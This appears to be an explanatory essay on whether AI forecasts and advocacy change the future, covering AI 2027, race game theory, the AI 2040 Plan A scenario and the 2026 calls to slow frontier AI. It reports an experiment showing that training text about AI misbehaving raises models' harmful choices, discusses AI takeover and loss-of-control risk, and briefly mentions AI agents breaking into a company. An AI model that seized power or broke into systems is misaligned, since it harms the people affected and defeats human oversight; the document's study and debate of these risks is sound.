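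Kokotajlo and Lifland write on the scenario's website that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is predictive accuracy. They thought progress during 2027 might plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. In the PDF edition, they call much of the scenario guesswork. In *50* (2026), an episode of the interview podcast AXRP, Lifland said they had wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that specific events were worth working through even if each was unlikely.

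Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, thought the scenario made bad outcomes more likely. Jessica quotes Huang's post about this and discusses it with her in the podcast episode *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. Huang argued that the charts, credentials and smooth narrative give most readers the impression that the events are nearly inevitable, while the authors' hope that they won't happen is in a footnote. She wanted the authors to show where people could intervene. A friend in AI safety had also told her that the scenario was depressing and discouraging.

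A possible defense of the story is that it does contain a choice, which determines which of the two endings occurs. Huang had noticed this choice and found it bleak, because the fate of humanity depends on whether a committee votes six to four or four to six. Readers who will never sit on that committee learn nothing about what they could do. Jessica added a comparison with climate science, where researchers often present a projection together with the action that would change it.

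According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said his group would publish recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who had seen where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to persuading a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence, and asked why the group hadn't waited until the recommendations were ready.

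Kokotajlo gave a longer answer in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview with the writer Jasmine Sun on jasmi.news. He said the objection kept him up at night a bit. He worried that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money from investors, and would cite competition with China as a reason to neglect safety. But he thought they would find some other justification if *AI 2027* didn't exist. He also thought the public had to know about a danger to avoid it. If a bus is heading for a cliff, he argued, it would be silly to keep quiet in case the driver accelerates.

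These two defences are hard to reconcile. If companies would have behaved the same way anyway, perhaps the public would have too, and then the scenario did little good as well as little harm. Kokotajlo can reply that a company looking for an excuse will always find one, whereas most voters had never thought about superintelligence. That may be true, but he had no measurements of how either group responds. Huang's only evidence for her charge was her friend's reaction. One discouraged reader shows that the scenario can demoralise people, but not that it does so more often than it prompts them to act.

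About a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks, and video versions had millions of views, according to an interview with Kokotajlo from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. The US vice-president, J. D. Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario.

### How has the scenario done so far?

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and numbers to be checked. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, found that specific predictions for August 2025 came true in September. The fullest assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimates that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

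| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

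The group got 65% by averaging across categories of prediction, so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 individual predictions, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, with a median of 84%. One of the lowest results, for how much AI speeds up AI research, is low partly because progress was slow and partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speedup. A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario.

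The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it gave itself a fairly modest grade on the numerical ones and published the individual results. It judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, which is a less strict test. Predicting a few months ahead that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable was also much easier than predicting a theft by Chinese spies in 2027. At the measured pace, the scenario's rapid advance to superintelligence would end in mid-2029 instead of late 2027, although the group later moved its forecasts earlier again.

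Even a perfect score wouldn't show that *AI 2027* caused what it predicted. It extrapolated trends in computing power and spending that were already under way, so the same trends could explain both the forecast and the events. In terms of the equation from 1954, if a forecaster publishes 0.8 and is right, we learn that f(0.8) = 0.8, but not what would have happened if she had published 0.2. Her record would look the same whether the chance would still have been 0.8, in which case her forecast had no effect, or would have been 0.2, in which case her forecast made the race more likely.

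A failed forecast is just as hard to interpret. If no race to superintelligence happens in 2027, the forecast may have been wrong about the technology, or its warning may have worked. The same problem arose after 1 January 2000, when few computers failed at the change of date. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, and others that the repairs had succeeded.

Readership doesn't settle the question either. A million visits show that people opened a page, but not whether or how they acted differently afterwards. One reader may have joined a campaign to slow AI down while another invested in chips. Researchers could measure the scenario's effect on beliefs and intentions by giving it to some people at random and a different text to others, as in the election experiments. They couldn't do the same with the heads of the few companies and governments that matter most. Investor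 presentations or official memos that relied on the scenario would be useful evidence about these leaders, but Kokotajlo's reply that whoever wrote them would have found another reason would still apply.

### Talk of a race

The worry that predicting a race might help start one predates *AI 2027*. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), distinguish the danger of talking about a race from the dangers of running one or of someone winning it. The talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful consultation look like a delay the country can't risk and makes it harder to argue for safeguards. If it persuades governments or companies that their rivals are racing, a real race may follow, in which developers neglect safety and the risk of conflict rises. A winner could then gain a dangerous amount of power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh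 suggest presenting AI as a shared project for the common good, and want researchers to challenge unsupported claims about a race.

The mechanism resembles the bank run. Each government may prefer that nobody races, but would rather race than be left behind, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The Cold War is a partial parallel. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, a belief Soviet leaders encouraged by boasting. The United States was expanding its own missile force when satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few. Soviet leaders then built many more. Fear of the supposed "missile gap" was one cause of the American expansion, though both countries had other reasons to arm.

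Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that rhetoric matters but don't measure how much. Their advice is also risky if a rival really is racing, because an official who hears only about shared projects may fail to prepare. She needs evidence of what the rival is doing. American satellites eventually provided this for missiles, and inspections of data centres might do so for AI. Inspections could work like deposit insurance, because a government that could check on its rival would have less reason to act on a rumour.

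### When AI systems learn from writing about AI

A forecast about AI can also affect AI systems even if no one believes it, because it can become part of their training data. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, including forecasts, arguments and fiction about machines that deceive people or seize power. They then ask the model to respond as an AI assistant. If most of the AI systems in its training text behave badly, the model may be more likely to behave badly in that role.

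Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and varied how much of the training text was about AI systems behaving well or badly. Some versions of the text included extra documents that the team had generated for the experiment. The researchers then described situations to the models in which an AI system could choose between an acceptable and a harmful action, and counted how often the models chose the harmful one.

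| Training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% |
| Ordinary text plus extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% |
| Text with discussion of AI filtered out | 31% |
| Text with extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% |

Because the team controlled the training text, this is evidence of cause and effect. Nobody has such evidence for how *AI 2027* affects its human readers. The differences shrank but didn't disappear after the further training that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant.

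Extra documents about bad behaviour raised its rate by only 6 percentage points, perhaps because ordinary text already contains so many, while documents about good behaviour lowered it by 36. So adding good examples would probably improve models' behaviour more than asking people to stop writing about the dangers.

These models were small by the standards of 2026, and they only answered written questions about what to do. A model that picks the acceptable answer in a written test may still act differently when it controls a computer for several hours. The team also added many documents, so the results don't show that a single scenario, even a famous one, noticeably affects a model trained on trillions of words. Testing that would require training the same model with and without *AI 2027* and everything written in response to it.

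In the interview with jasmi.news, Kokotajlo took this possibility much less seriously than the effect on investors. He said developers should remove his scenario from their training data, but nobody should trust an AI system whose good behaviour depended on never having read such a story. He is right that such a system would be fragile, since it could find the story later in a web search. But the experiment by Tice and colleagues suggests that training text can make harmful choices more or less likely. A developer that improves the text still needs other safeguards, but they may have fewer harmful choices to catch.

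## When does promoting a favoured future make it more likely?

A forecaster may change the future by accident, but an advocate tries to change it on purpose. A campaigner who wants governments to slow AI development describes a future in which they did, and hopes that people who like it will help to bring it about. An investor who wants faster development does the same with a different future. Their reasoning has three premises:

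1. Which future occurs depends partly on what many people, companies and governments do.
2. What they do depends partly on what they want and what they expect others to do.
3. Advocacy can change what they want and expect.

It follows that advocacy can change which future occurs. The premises are hard to dispute because each claims so little. They leave open how large the effect is and which way it goes, which depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before:

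change in the chance of a future = change in beliefs × response of actions to beliefs × response of that chance to actions

If any factor is zero, the campaign achieves nothing. For example, a company's expectations about its rivals may have no effect on what it does. If one factor is negative, the campaign makes its favoured future less likely.

### Two games

Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow their AI development or race. These invented figures show what a country gets, depending on what the other does.

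| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could catch a hare alone. If a government thinks the other will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3, so slowing is better when *q* is above 75%.

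If each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will slow down, both race and get 3, although both could have had 4 by slowing down. A campaign that raised both estimates to 80% would make them both slow down, without any new law, new technology or change in what either government wants. Either expectation would prove correct, like the two correct forecasts of a race to AGI.

A campaign that raised both estimates from 20% to 60% could produce no visible change, even though it had moved them most of the way to the level needed for slowing. So a lack of visible results doesn't prove that a campaign is failing, but it doesn't show that success is near either. Having more rivals also makes slowing harder. If a company has three rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing, the chance that all three do is about 73%.

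Changed expectations aren't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country does best by racing while the other slows.

| | The other slows | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Racing now earns a country one point more than slowing, whatever the other country does. Even if a campaigner convinced each government that the other was certain to slow, both would still race and get 1 point each instead of 3, so getting them to slow requires changing the payoffs.

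Verification is one way to do that. Suppose each country has a chance *v* of catching the other racing early enough to join in, so that both then get 1. Racing against a country that slows is now worth 4 − 3*v* on average, and slowing against a country that races is worth *v*. Slowing is the better choice when

q > (1 − v) / 2v

If inspectors would catch half of all violations, slowing is better for a government once the chance that the other will slow is above 50%. If they would catch 90%, a chance of about 6% is enough. If they would catch a third or fewer, slowing is never better. Changing what each government expects of the other helps only if inspections are good enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

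### Which game describes AI competition?

People who think AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma expect a country that races alone to gain a large advantage. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes a slowdown by American companies alone as a "unilateral handicap". It also suggests that China might refuse a joint slowdown because Chinese models seem to be catching up and China is adding electricity supply much faster than the United States, so a limit now would take effect just as its advantages were growing. If Chinese leaders see things this way, the problem is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because they would rather both countries raced than both slowed.

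Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argued in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that an arms race is a poor model of AI development if the AI may destroy the winner. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar point in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), where he compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country's nuclear weapons are extremely unlikely to explode by accident, and a president can't use them to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems could well turn on the country that builds them, and that a leader who controlled them could use them to end democracy.

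Even a modest risk of this kind changes the game. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it goes well and −10 if the country loses control of its AI systems. If *L* is the chance of losing control, racing alone has an expected value of

4 × (1 − L) − 10 × L

That is less than 3, the value of slowing together, once *L* is above about 7%. Many AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe higher than that. But which game the two countries are playing depends on what their leaders believe, and a president who puts *L* at 1% is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

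How much one side loses by slowing alone is also in dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, puts Chinese companies six or seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow so closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held every new model back for six months, their Chinese rivals would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. If slowing alone is worth 2 in the stag hunt instead of 0, the required chance that the other side will slow falls from 75% to 50%.

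These lead times are hard to measure, and the argument would weaken if Chinese companies came to rely less on American models. But the argument suggests that American politicians are too pessimistic when they assume that slowing down unilaterally means certain defeat. Slowing down is easier for companies within one country than for two rival states, because a single government can impose the same limit on all the companies.

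### Money, talent and hidden majorities

A vision can also attract the people and money needed to carry it out. In the sociology of expectations, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described in 1998 how promises about a technology turn into requirements. Researchers promise a result to win funding, funders expect progress towards it, and rival laboratories feel obliged to start similar work. By then even a sceptical company may join in, because it would lose more by staying out if the technology succeeded than by joining in if it failed.

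Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for visions of a good future, achieved through technology, that a nation's institutions come to share. *Containing the Atom* (2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the atom as a dangerous force that a responsible government could contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these visions help explain why the two countries responded so differently to accidents and protests. But a vision's influence is hard to separate from the interests behind it. South Korea, for example, also had a practical reason to want nuclear power, because it had very little fuel of its own.

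Sometimes a campaigner only has to show people what others already want. In *Americans Experience a False Social Reality* (2022), Gregg Sparkman, Nathan Geiger and Elke Weber surveyed 6,119 Americans about climate policies such as a carbon tax. Between 66% and 80% supported the policies, but people guessed on average that only 37–43% did. Supporters who wrongly believe they are in a minority may keep quiet, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

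The survey didn't test whether correcting the mistake changes what people do, but an experiment in Saudi Arabia tested this for a different belief. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in their sample thought women should be able to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service from about 23% to about 32%.

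This works for a campaigner only if her view is more common than people think. If support for slowing AI turned out to be lower than politicians believed, publishing the figure would hurt her cause. People who agree with a policy in a survey may also stop supporting it when it requires them to give something up. An employee of an AI company risks more by signing a letter than by answering a pollster, so a long list of signatures gives colleagues who thought they were alone better evidence than a poll that others share their view.

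### Working backward from a wanted future

An advocate who wants a particular future needs to know what would have to happen first. In *Energy Backcasting* (1982), John Robinson, a Canadian energy researcher, proposed choosing a desirable energy system several decades ahead and working backward to the present to see whether it was achievable and what it would require. Energy planners had usually forecast how much energy people would use and then asked how to supply it.

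He set out the steps in *Futures Under Glass* (1990). Analysts state their goals and limits, describe the present system and the outside forces acting on it, and write a scenario that leads from the present system to the goals. Then they examine the scenario's economic, social and environmental effects. If the path is impossible or its effects are unacceptable, they change the goals or the path and try again.

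Suppose two governments want to monitor each other's AI data centres from the start of 2029. In *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that the necessary technology would take one or two years to develop. To allow the full two years, someone would have to start by the beginning of 2027, before either government had agreed to anything. Someone who expected no agreement would see no reason to start, and without the technology an agreement would be harder to reach.

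Backcasting can find a path on which every step is possible, but the people who would have to take those steps may have no reason to. Scenario scrutiny can catch this because it follows the story forward from the present.

### AI 2040: Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a normative scenario, which describes a future its authors want and a path to it. The announcement, *AI 2040*, calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction", but also "plausible enough to aim for". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wants development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

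In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the new president proposes a deal that China accepts. The two countries locate the world's AI chips, pause the training of new models, and inspect each other's data centres. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles, which Kokotajlo sets out in 80,000 Hours' *#253*:

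- Countries buy time by banning the rapid acceleration that would follow if AI systems took over AI research.
- Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, while customers' use of those models stays private.
- Many companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly.
- If the deal collapses, the countries destroy the data centres they have built since it began.

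AI development stops in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. People keep these systems under close guard and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

The deal is designed for two governments that don't trust each other, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Only a few factories make AI chips, and most of the chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. To make the last principle credible, the United States would build new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without attacking its rival's territory.

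In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland remarked that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Plan A, they and their co-authors try to keep the two apart. The American government makes the choices they recommend, and everyone else is supposed to respond as they really would. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the drafts, still found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. The distinction matters because a politician who wants to adopt the plan has to know which parts she can drop. Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates the goals from the parts included for realism.

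The authors advocate Plan A but give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, according to the 80,000 Hours summary. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports slightly different figures, taken from one of the plan's supplements. These figures are second-hand, and Hamamoto, who works for a consultancy, used AI to help produce the article. The chances of avoiding a takeover are estimates by one author, Eli Lifland, for each plan if a government or company attempts it from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

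| Plan | Time from automated programmers to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's programme and use the time for safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
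| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The authors' individual estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under racing range from 10% to 55%, so the ranking of the plans is more informative than any one figure.

### What critics say about Plan A

Many critics reject the premise of Plan A. On the blog thezvi, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to start, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. The blogger expects superintelligence soon but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose the plan and say so.

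Others accept the premise but doubt the politics. One reader of the announcement asked why an American government that thought AI companies were too powerful wouldn't take them over, and couldn't find that possibility in the scenario. Kyle Corbitt, whom thezvi also quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country because it is a soft target for the United States. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, dismissed the scenario's 50% economic growth in a single year as close to "science fantasy". The deal could survive much slower growth, but the scenario relies on the new wealth to pay people who lose their jobs, so its account of how voters stay content would need to change.

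Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but he would prefer Plan S, a complete shutdown of frontier development, because he expects people working with AI systems on safety to settle on wrong answers. He thinks attempting Plan A might produce the evidence that persuades leaders to adopt Plan S. The authors are sympathetic to a shutdown but expect it to break down. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on how long an agreement would hold and how hard the safety problem is, neither of which is known.

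Kokotajlo has changed his mind about one step. In an August 2026 Lawfare podcast, he regretted that nothing important happens in the story until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States is more likely to get a deal if it regulates its own companies first. In the stag hunt, such a law would raise China's estimate of *q*, because the burden on American companies would make it credible evidence that the United States meant to slow down.

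### Visions of fast progress

People who want rapid AI development also promote a favoured future, and their visions need the same tests. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined AI compressing 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He described what might happen if everything went right and left most of the risks aside, so the essay only partly explains how to reach that future. It doesn't cover how companies would keep control of such systems, or who would stop a company from using its lead to take power.

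Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) explained more of how to reach the future it favoured. He wanted the United States to stay far enough ahead of China to have time to work on safety. But if the lead is about six months, as Kokotajlo and ChinaTalk both estimate, using all of it for safety work would give only six months. Aschenbrenner could answer that tighter security and export controls would lengthen the lead. He would then have to explain how China would respond to those measures, just as Plan A has to explain why China would sign.

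Visions of fast progress have a large practical advantage because they mostly require investors and companies to do what is already profitable. They need no treaty, and each participant can join without waiting for the others. The Brussels Times reports that the largest data-centre companies issued more than $350 billion in bonds in 2026. But this money also brought opposition. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres, and local resistance blocked or delayed some 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of the year. Supporters of fast progress who leave out this resistance make the same mistake as campaigners who leave out China.

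### The calls to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter. He found this very encouraging because the companies had basically said until then that they would race.

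Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #43*, saw the letter as a sign that the companies recognised a collective action problem, in which each would slow only if the others did. He favours continued AI progress and had been deeply skeptical that governments would delay it. He also wondered whether forecasters had already expected a slowdown, which might explain why the AGI dates on two prediction sites kept moving later despite news of rapid progress. One could test this by asking the forecasters when they expect AGI with a deliberate slowdown and when they expect it without one.

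On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours, according to PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the call, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia resisted it.

Governments were less receptive. Amodei had called for pacing AI development alongside tighter export controls to preserve democracies' lead, and China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering. President Trump wrote that he wanted AI "exactly where it is". When he met Xi Jinping later that month, they agreed on a line for reporting AI emergencies but not on a slowdown. An American call to slow down that also aims to keep America ahead may make China less confident that America would really slow down.

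thezvi's *AI #196* reported that by late November OpenAI had released new models, published a measure of how well its basic models predict text, and proposed that companies use the measure to pace development. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described a second essay by Amodei, which set out five elements for AI legislation, and OpenAI's decision to let at least some outside evaluators work inside the company. A shared measure and resident evaluators could make it easier to check who is slowing, which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires. The new releases don't prove that the calls had no effect, because nobody knows how fast the companies would otherwise have moved.

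The employees' letter came about three weeks after Plan A, and Amodei's essay two months after it, but this timing doesn't show that Plan A caused either. OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face in July, and that attack might have produced the letter without any scenario. AI systems had also become much more capable. An open letter in March 2023 had asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and the leading companies did not pause. So a public call isn't enough by itself, though the 2026 letter might have mattered more because employees signed it and a recent attack made the danger easier to believe.

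The companies also had commercial reasons to welcome a slowdown. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, so developers could earn more by selling their existing ones. Regulation might also hurt their cheaper Chinese and open-weight rivals. A company that profits from a policy may still be right about the danger, but its support is weaker evidence that an argument persuaded it. Drafts of the letter, or interviews with signatories about when and why they changed their minds, would be better evidence than the order of events.

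### When promotion fails or backfires

Some visions attract funding for years and still don't come true. In 2004 Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California, promised a "hydrogen highway" of fuelling stations across the state by 2010. By that year only a handful of stations were open to the public, and battery-powered cars later took most of the market intended for hydrogen cars. Hydrogen cars and stations were of little use without each other, so a shared expectation that both would be built could have helped, but it couldn't make hydrogen cheap.

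Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, was supposed to produce computers that could reason and understand language within about ten years. It fell far short. But it alarmed other governments, and its promoters helped to set off a race for the technology, with the United States and Britain soon starting large computing programmes of their own.

Partial success can also be dangerous. Under Plan A, countries go on building data centres while they hold back AI research. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power would make research about three times as fast, so a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after such a build-up, a step to superintelligence that would have taken a year might take five weeks. The plan to destroy new data centres is meant to prevent this, but governments would find it one of the hardest parts to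 accept. Companies would also have published their research methods, which rivals could keep using. Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, thinks Plan A would still do good if governments carried it out badly, because inspections and openness achieve a lot by themselves. That seems more likely if the inspections survive than if the whole deal fails.

Warnings meant to deter people from building a technology can instead attract them to it. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. They founded OpenAI that year. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about AI, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding, and playing a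 critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

This is better evidence than the order of events, because one of the people involved described his own reasons, and the 2015 message was written before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. It still doesn't show that the warnings made AGI arrive sooner overall. Altman had reasons to tease a prominent critic, and advances in machine learning were already attracting commercial investment. The warnings also drew people into safety research.

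The 2015 message suggests that a warning about AI can backfire when it convinces people that nobody can stop the technology. Altman believed AI was dangerous, but joining the race seemed responsible to him because he also believed nobody could stop it. A campaigner's warning may therefore be less likely to backfire if she also explains how governments could slow down together.

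## Should advocates aim for what is best or what is likely, and must they expect to succeed?

A campaigner may know how governments could slow AI development together and still expect that they won't. Moral philosophers use a standard case to discuss whether people should aim for the best they could do or allow for what would really happen. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Nobody could do it better, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write the review. If he declines, the editor will find a less suitable reviewer who will write one. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case famous in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

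Suppose someone is asked to write a review but would not write it if he accepted. Accepting and writing it is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Actualists say he should decline, because declining would lead to a better outcome than accepting. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and he could write the review if he chose to. If he is unsure whether he would write it, an actualist can use his credence *p* that he would. Accepting is then worth 10*p*, which is better than declining when *p* is above 50%.

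Possibilists object that actualism lets Procrastinate use his own laziness as an excuse. Actualists can answer that a missing review does the same harm whoever is to blame for it. But actualism also oddly implies that he ought to decline and that he ought to accept and write the review, since that is the best whole course of action he could take, even though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a philosophy blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review. If he did accept and write it, they argue, that reason would no longer apply, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

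A campaigner has a similar problem when the best policy works only if others follow through. A strict national limit on training large AI models might be worth 10 if other governments copied it and 0 if they didn't, while a modest law is worth 5 either way. Possibilists and actualists disagree about how to treat a person's *own* future choices, such as whether Procrastinate writes the review. The campaigner can't decide what foreign governments do, so a possibilist, like an actualist, would want her to consider how they would really respond.

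The dispute does apply to the campaigner's own persistence if she is considering a ten-year campaign that she would probably abandon after two years. It may also apply to a parliament that could pass a strict law and then fail to fund inspectors. If we think of humanity as a single agent, a possibilist could say that it ought to stop building dangerous AI because it is able to, which may be true but doesn't settle what any one person should demand.

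### Half of the best plan

If governments won't carry out the whole of the best plan, getting them to do as much of it as possible can make things worse. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). An economy must meet a set of conditions to be efficient. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions can't hold, the best available policy generally breaks some of the others too, and meeting more of them can make people worse off.

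A polluting monopoly is a common illustration. The company produces too little, in order to keep its price high, but it also has a reason to produce too much if it pays nothing for the damage its pollution does. Breaking up the monopoly would remove the reason to restrict output, but pollution would rise along with output, and the extra pollution could do more harm than the lower price does good.

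In a hypothetical AI plan, companies publish how they train their models and countries inspect each other's data centres.

| | Inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their methods | 100 | −20 |
| Companies keep their methods secret | 30 | 0 |

The two parts work well together, because many companies can catch up with the leader while inspectors make sure that nobody uses the published methods in secret. Without inspections, publication helps anyone who wants to race. A campaigner who wins publication first, hoping that inspections will follow, has moved the world from 0 to −20. She should start with inspections, which are worth 30 by themselves. The theory implies that she has to check what each part would do without the rest, not that half a plan is always harmful.

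### Comparing two demands

Suppose a campaigner can demand an international treaty worth 100, which has a 5% chance of success, or a modest law worth 10, which has a 60% chance. The treaty's expected value is 5 and the law's is 6, so she should demand the law. If the treaty's chance were 7%, she should demand the treaty. The threshold is 6%, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI treaty that precisely. *AI 2040: Plan A*, for example, gives figures from 3% to 15% for its own plan.

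This calculation also uses the wrong probabilities, because it should count only the difference she makes. If the treaty would have had a 4% chance without her campaign, she adds one percentage point, which is worth 1. If the law would have had a 55% chance anyway, she adds five points, which are worth only 0.5. She should then demand the treaty, even though the law scored higher in the first calculation. Estimating how much a campaign changes a probability is even harder than estimating the probability.

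One demand can also change the chances of the other. If a campaign for the treaty fails, parliament may pass the modest law as a compromise. With the original figures, and a chance *c* that this happens after the treaty fails, demanding the treaty is worth

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × *c* × 10

That is more than 6 when *c* is above about 11%. But if passing the law raised the chance of a later treaty by three percentage points, demanding the law would be worth 6 + 0.6 × 0.03 × 100 = 7.8. The law might equally lower the chance of a treaty by persuading voters that the problem was solved.

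The British campaign against slavery faced this choice in 1787. Most of the London committee that started it wanted to oppose only the slave trade, which they thought Parliament might ban. They expected that planters who could no longer buy more people would have to give better treatment to the people they already held. Granville Sharp, who became the committee's chairman, told the others he wanted to oppose slavery itself. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most British colonies in 1833. One can argue that the first victory built the movement that won the second, or that the modest demand left people enslaved for another generation. It is hard to say which is right, because we can't observe what would have happened if the committee had followed Sharp.

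Opinion polls give some idea of what is feasible now. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. The survey found negligible differences between the parties. This is evidence for the modest law, but weak evidence that it would pass, because voters can prefer a policy in a survey and never think about it at an election.

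What people ask for also affects what is feasible. The post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, but said she couldn't act without public support. If every campaigner waited for politicians like her to move first, that support might never appear.

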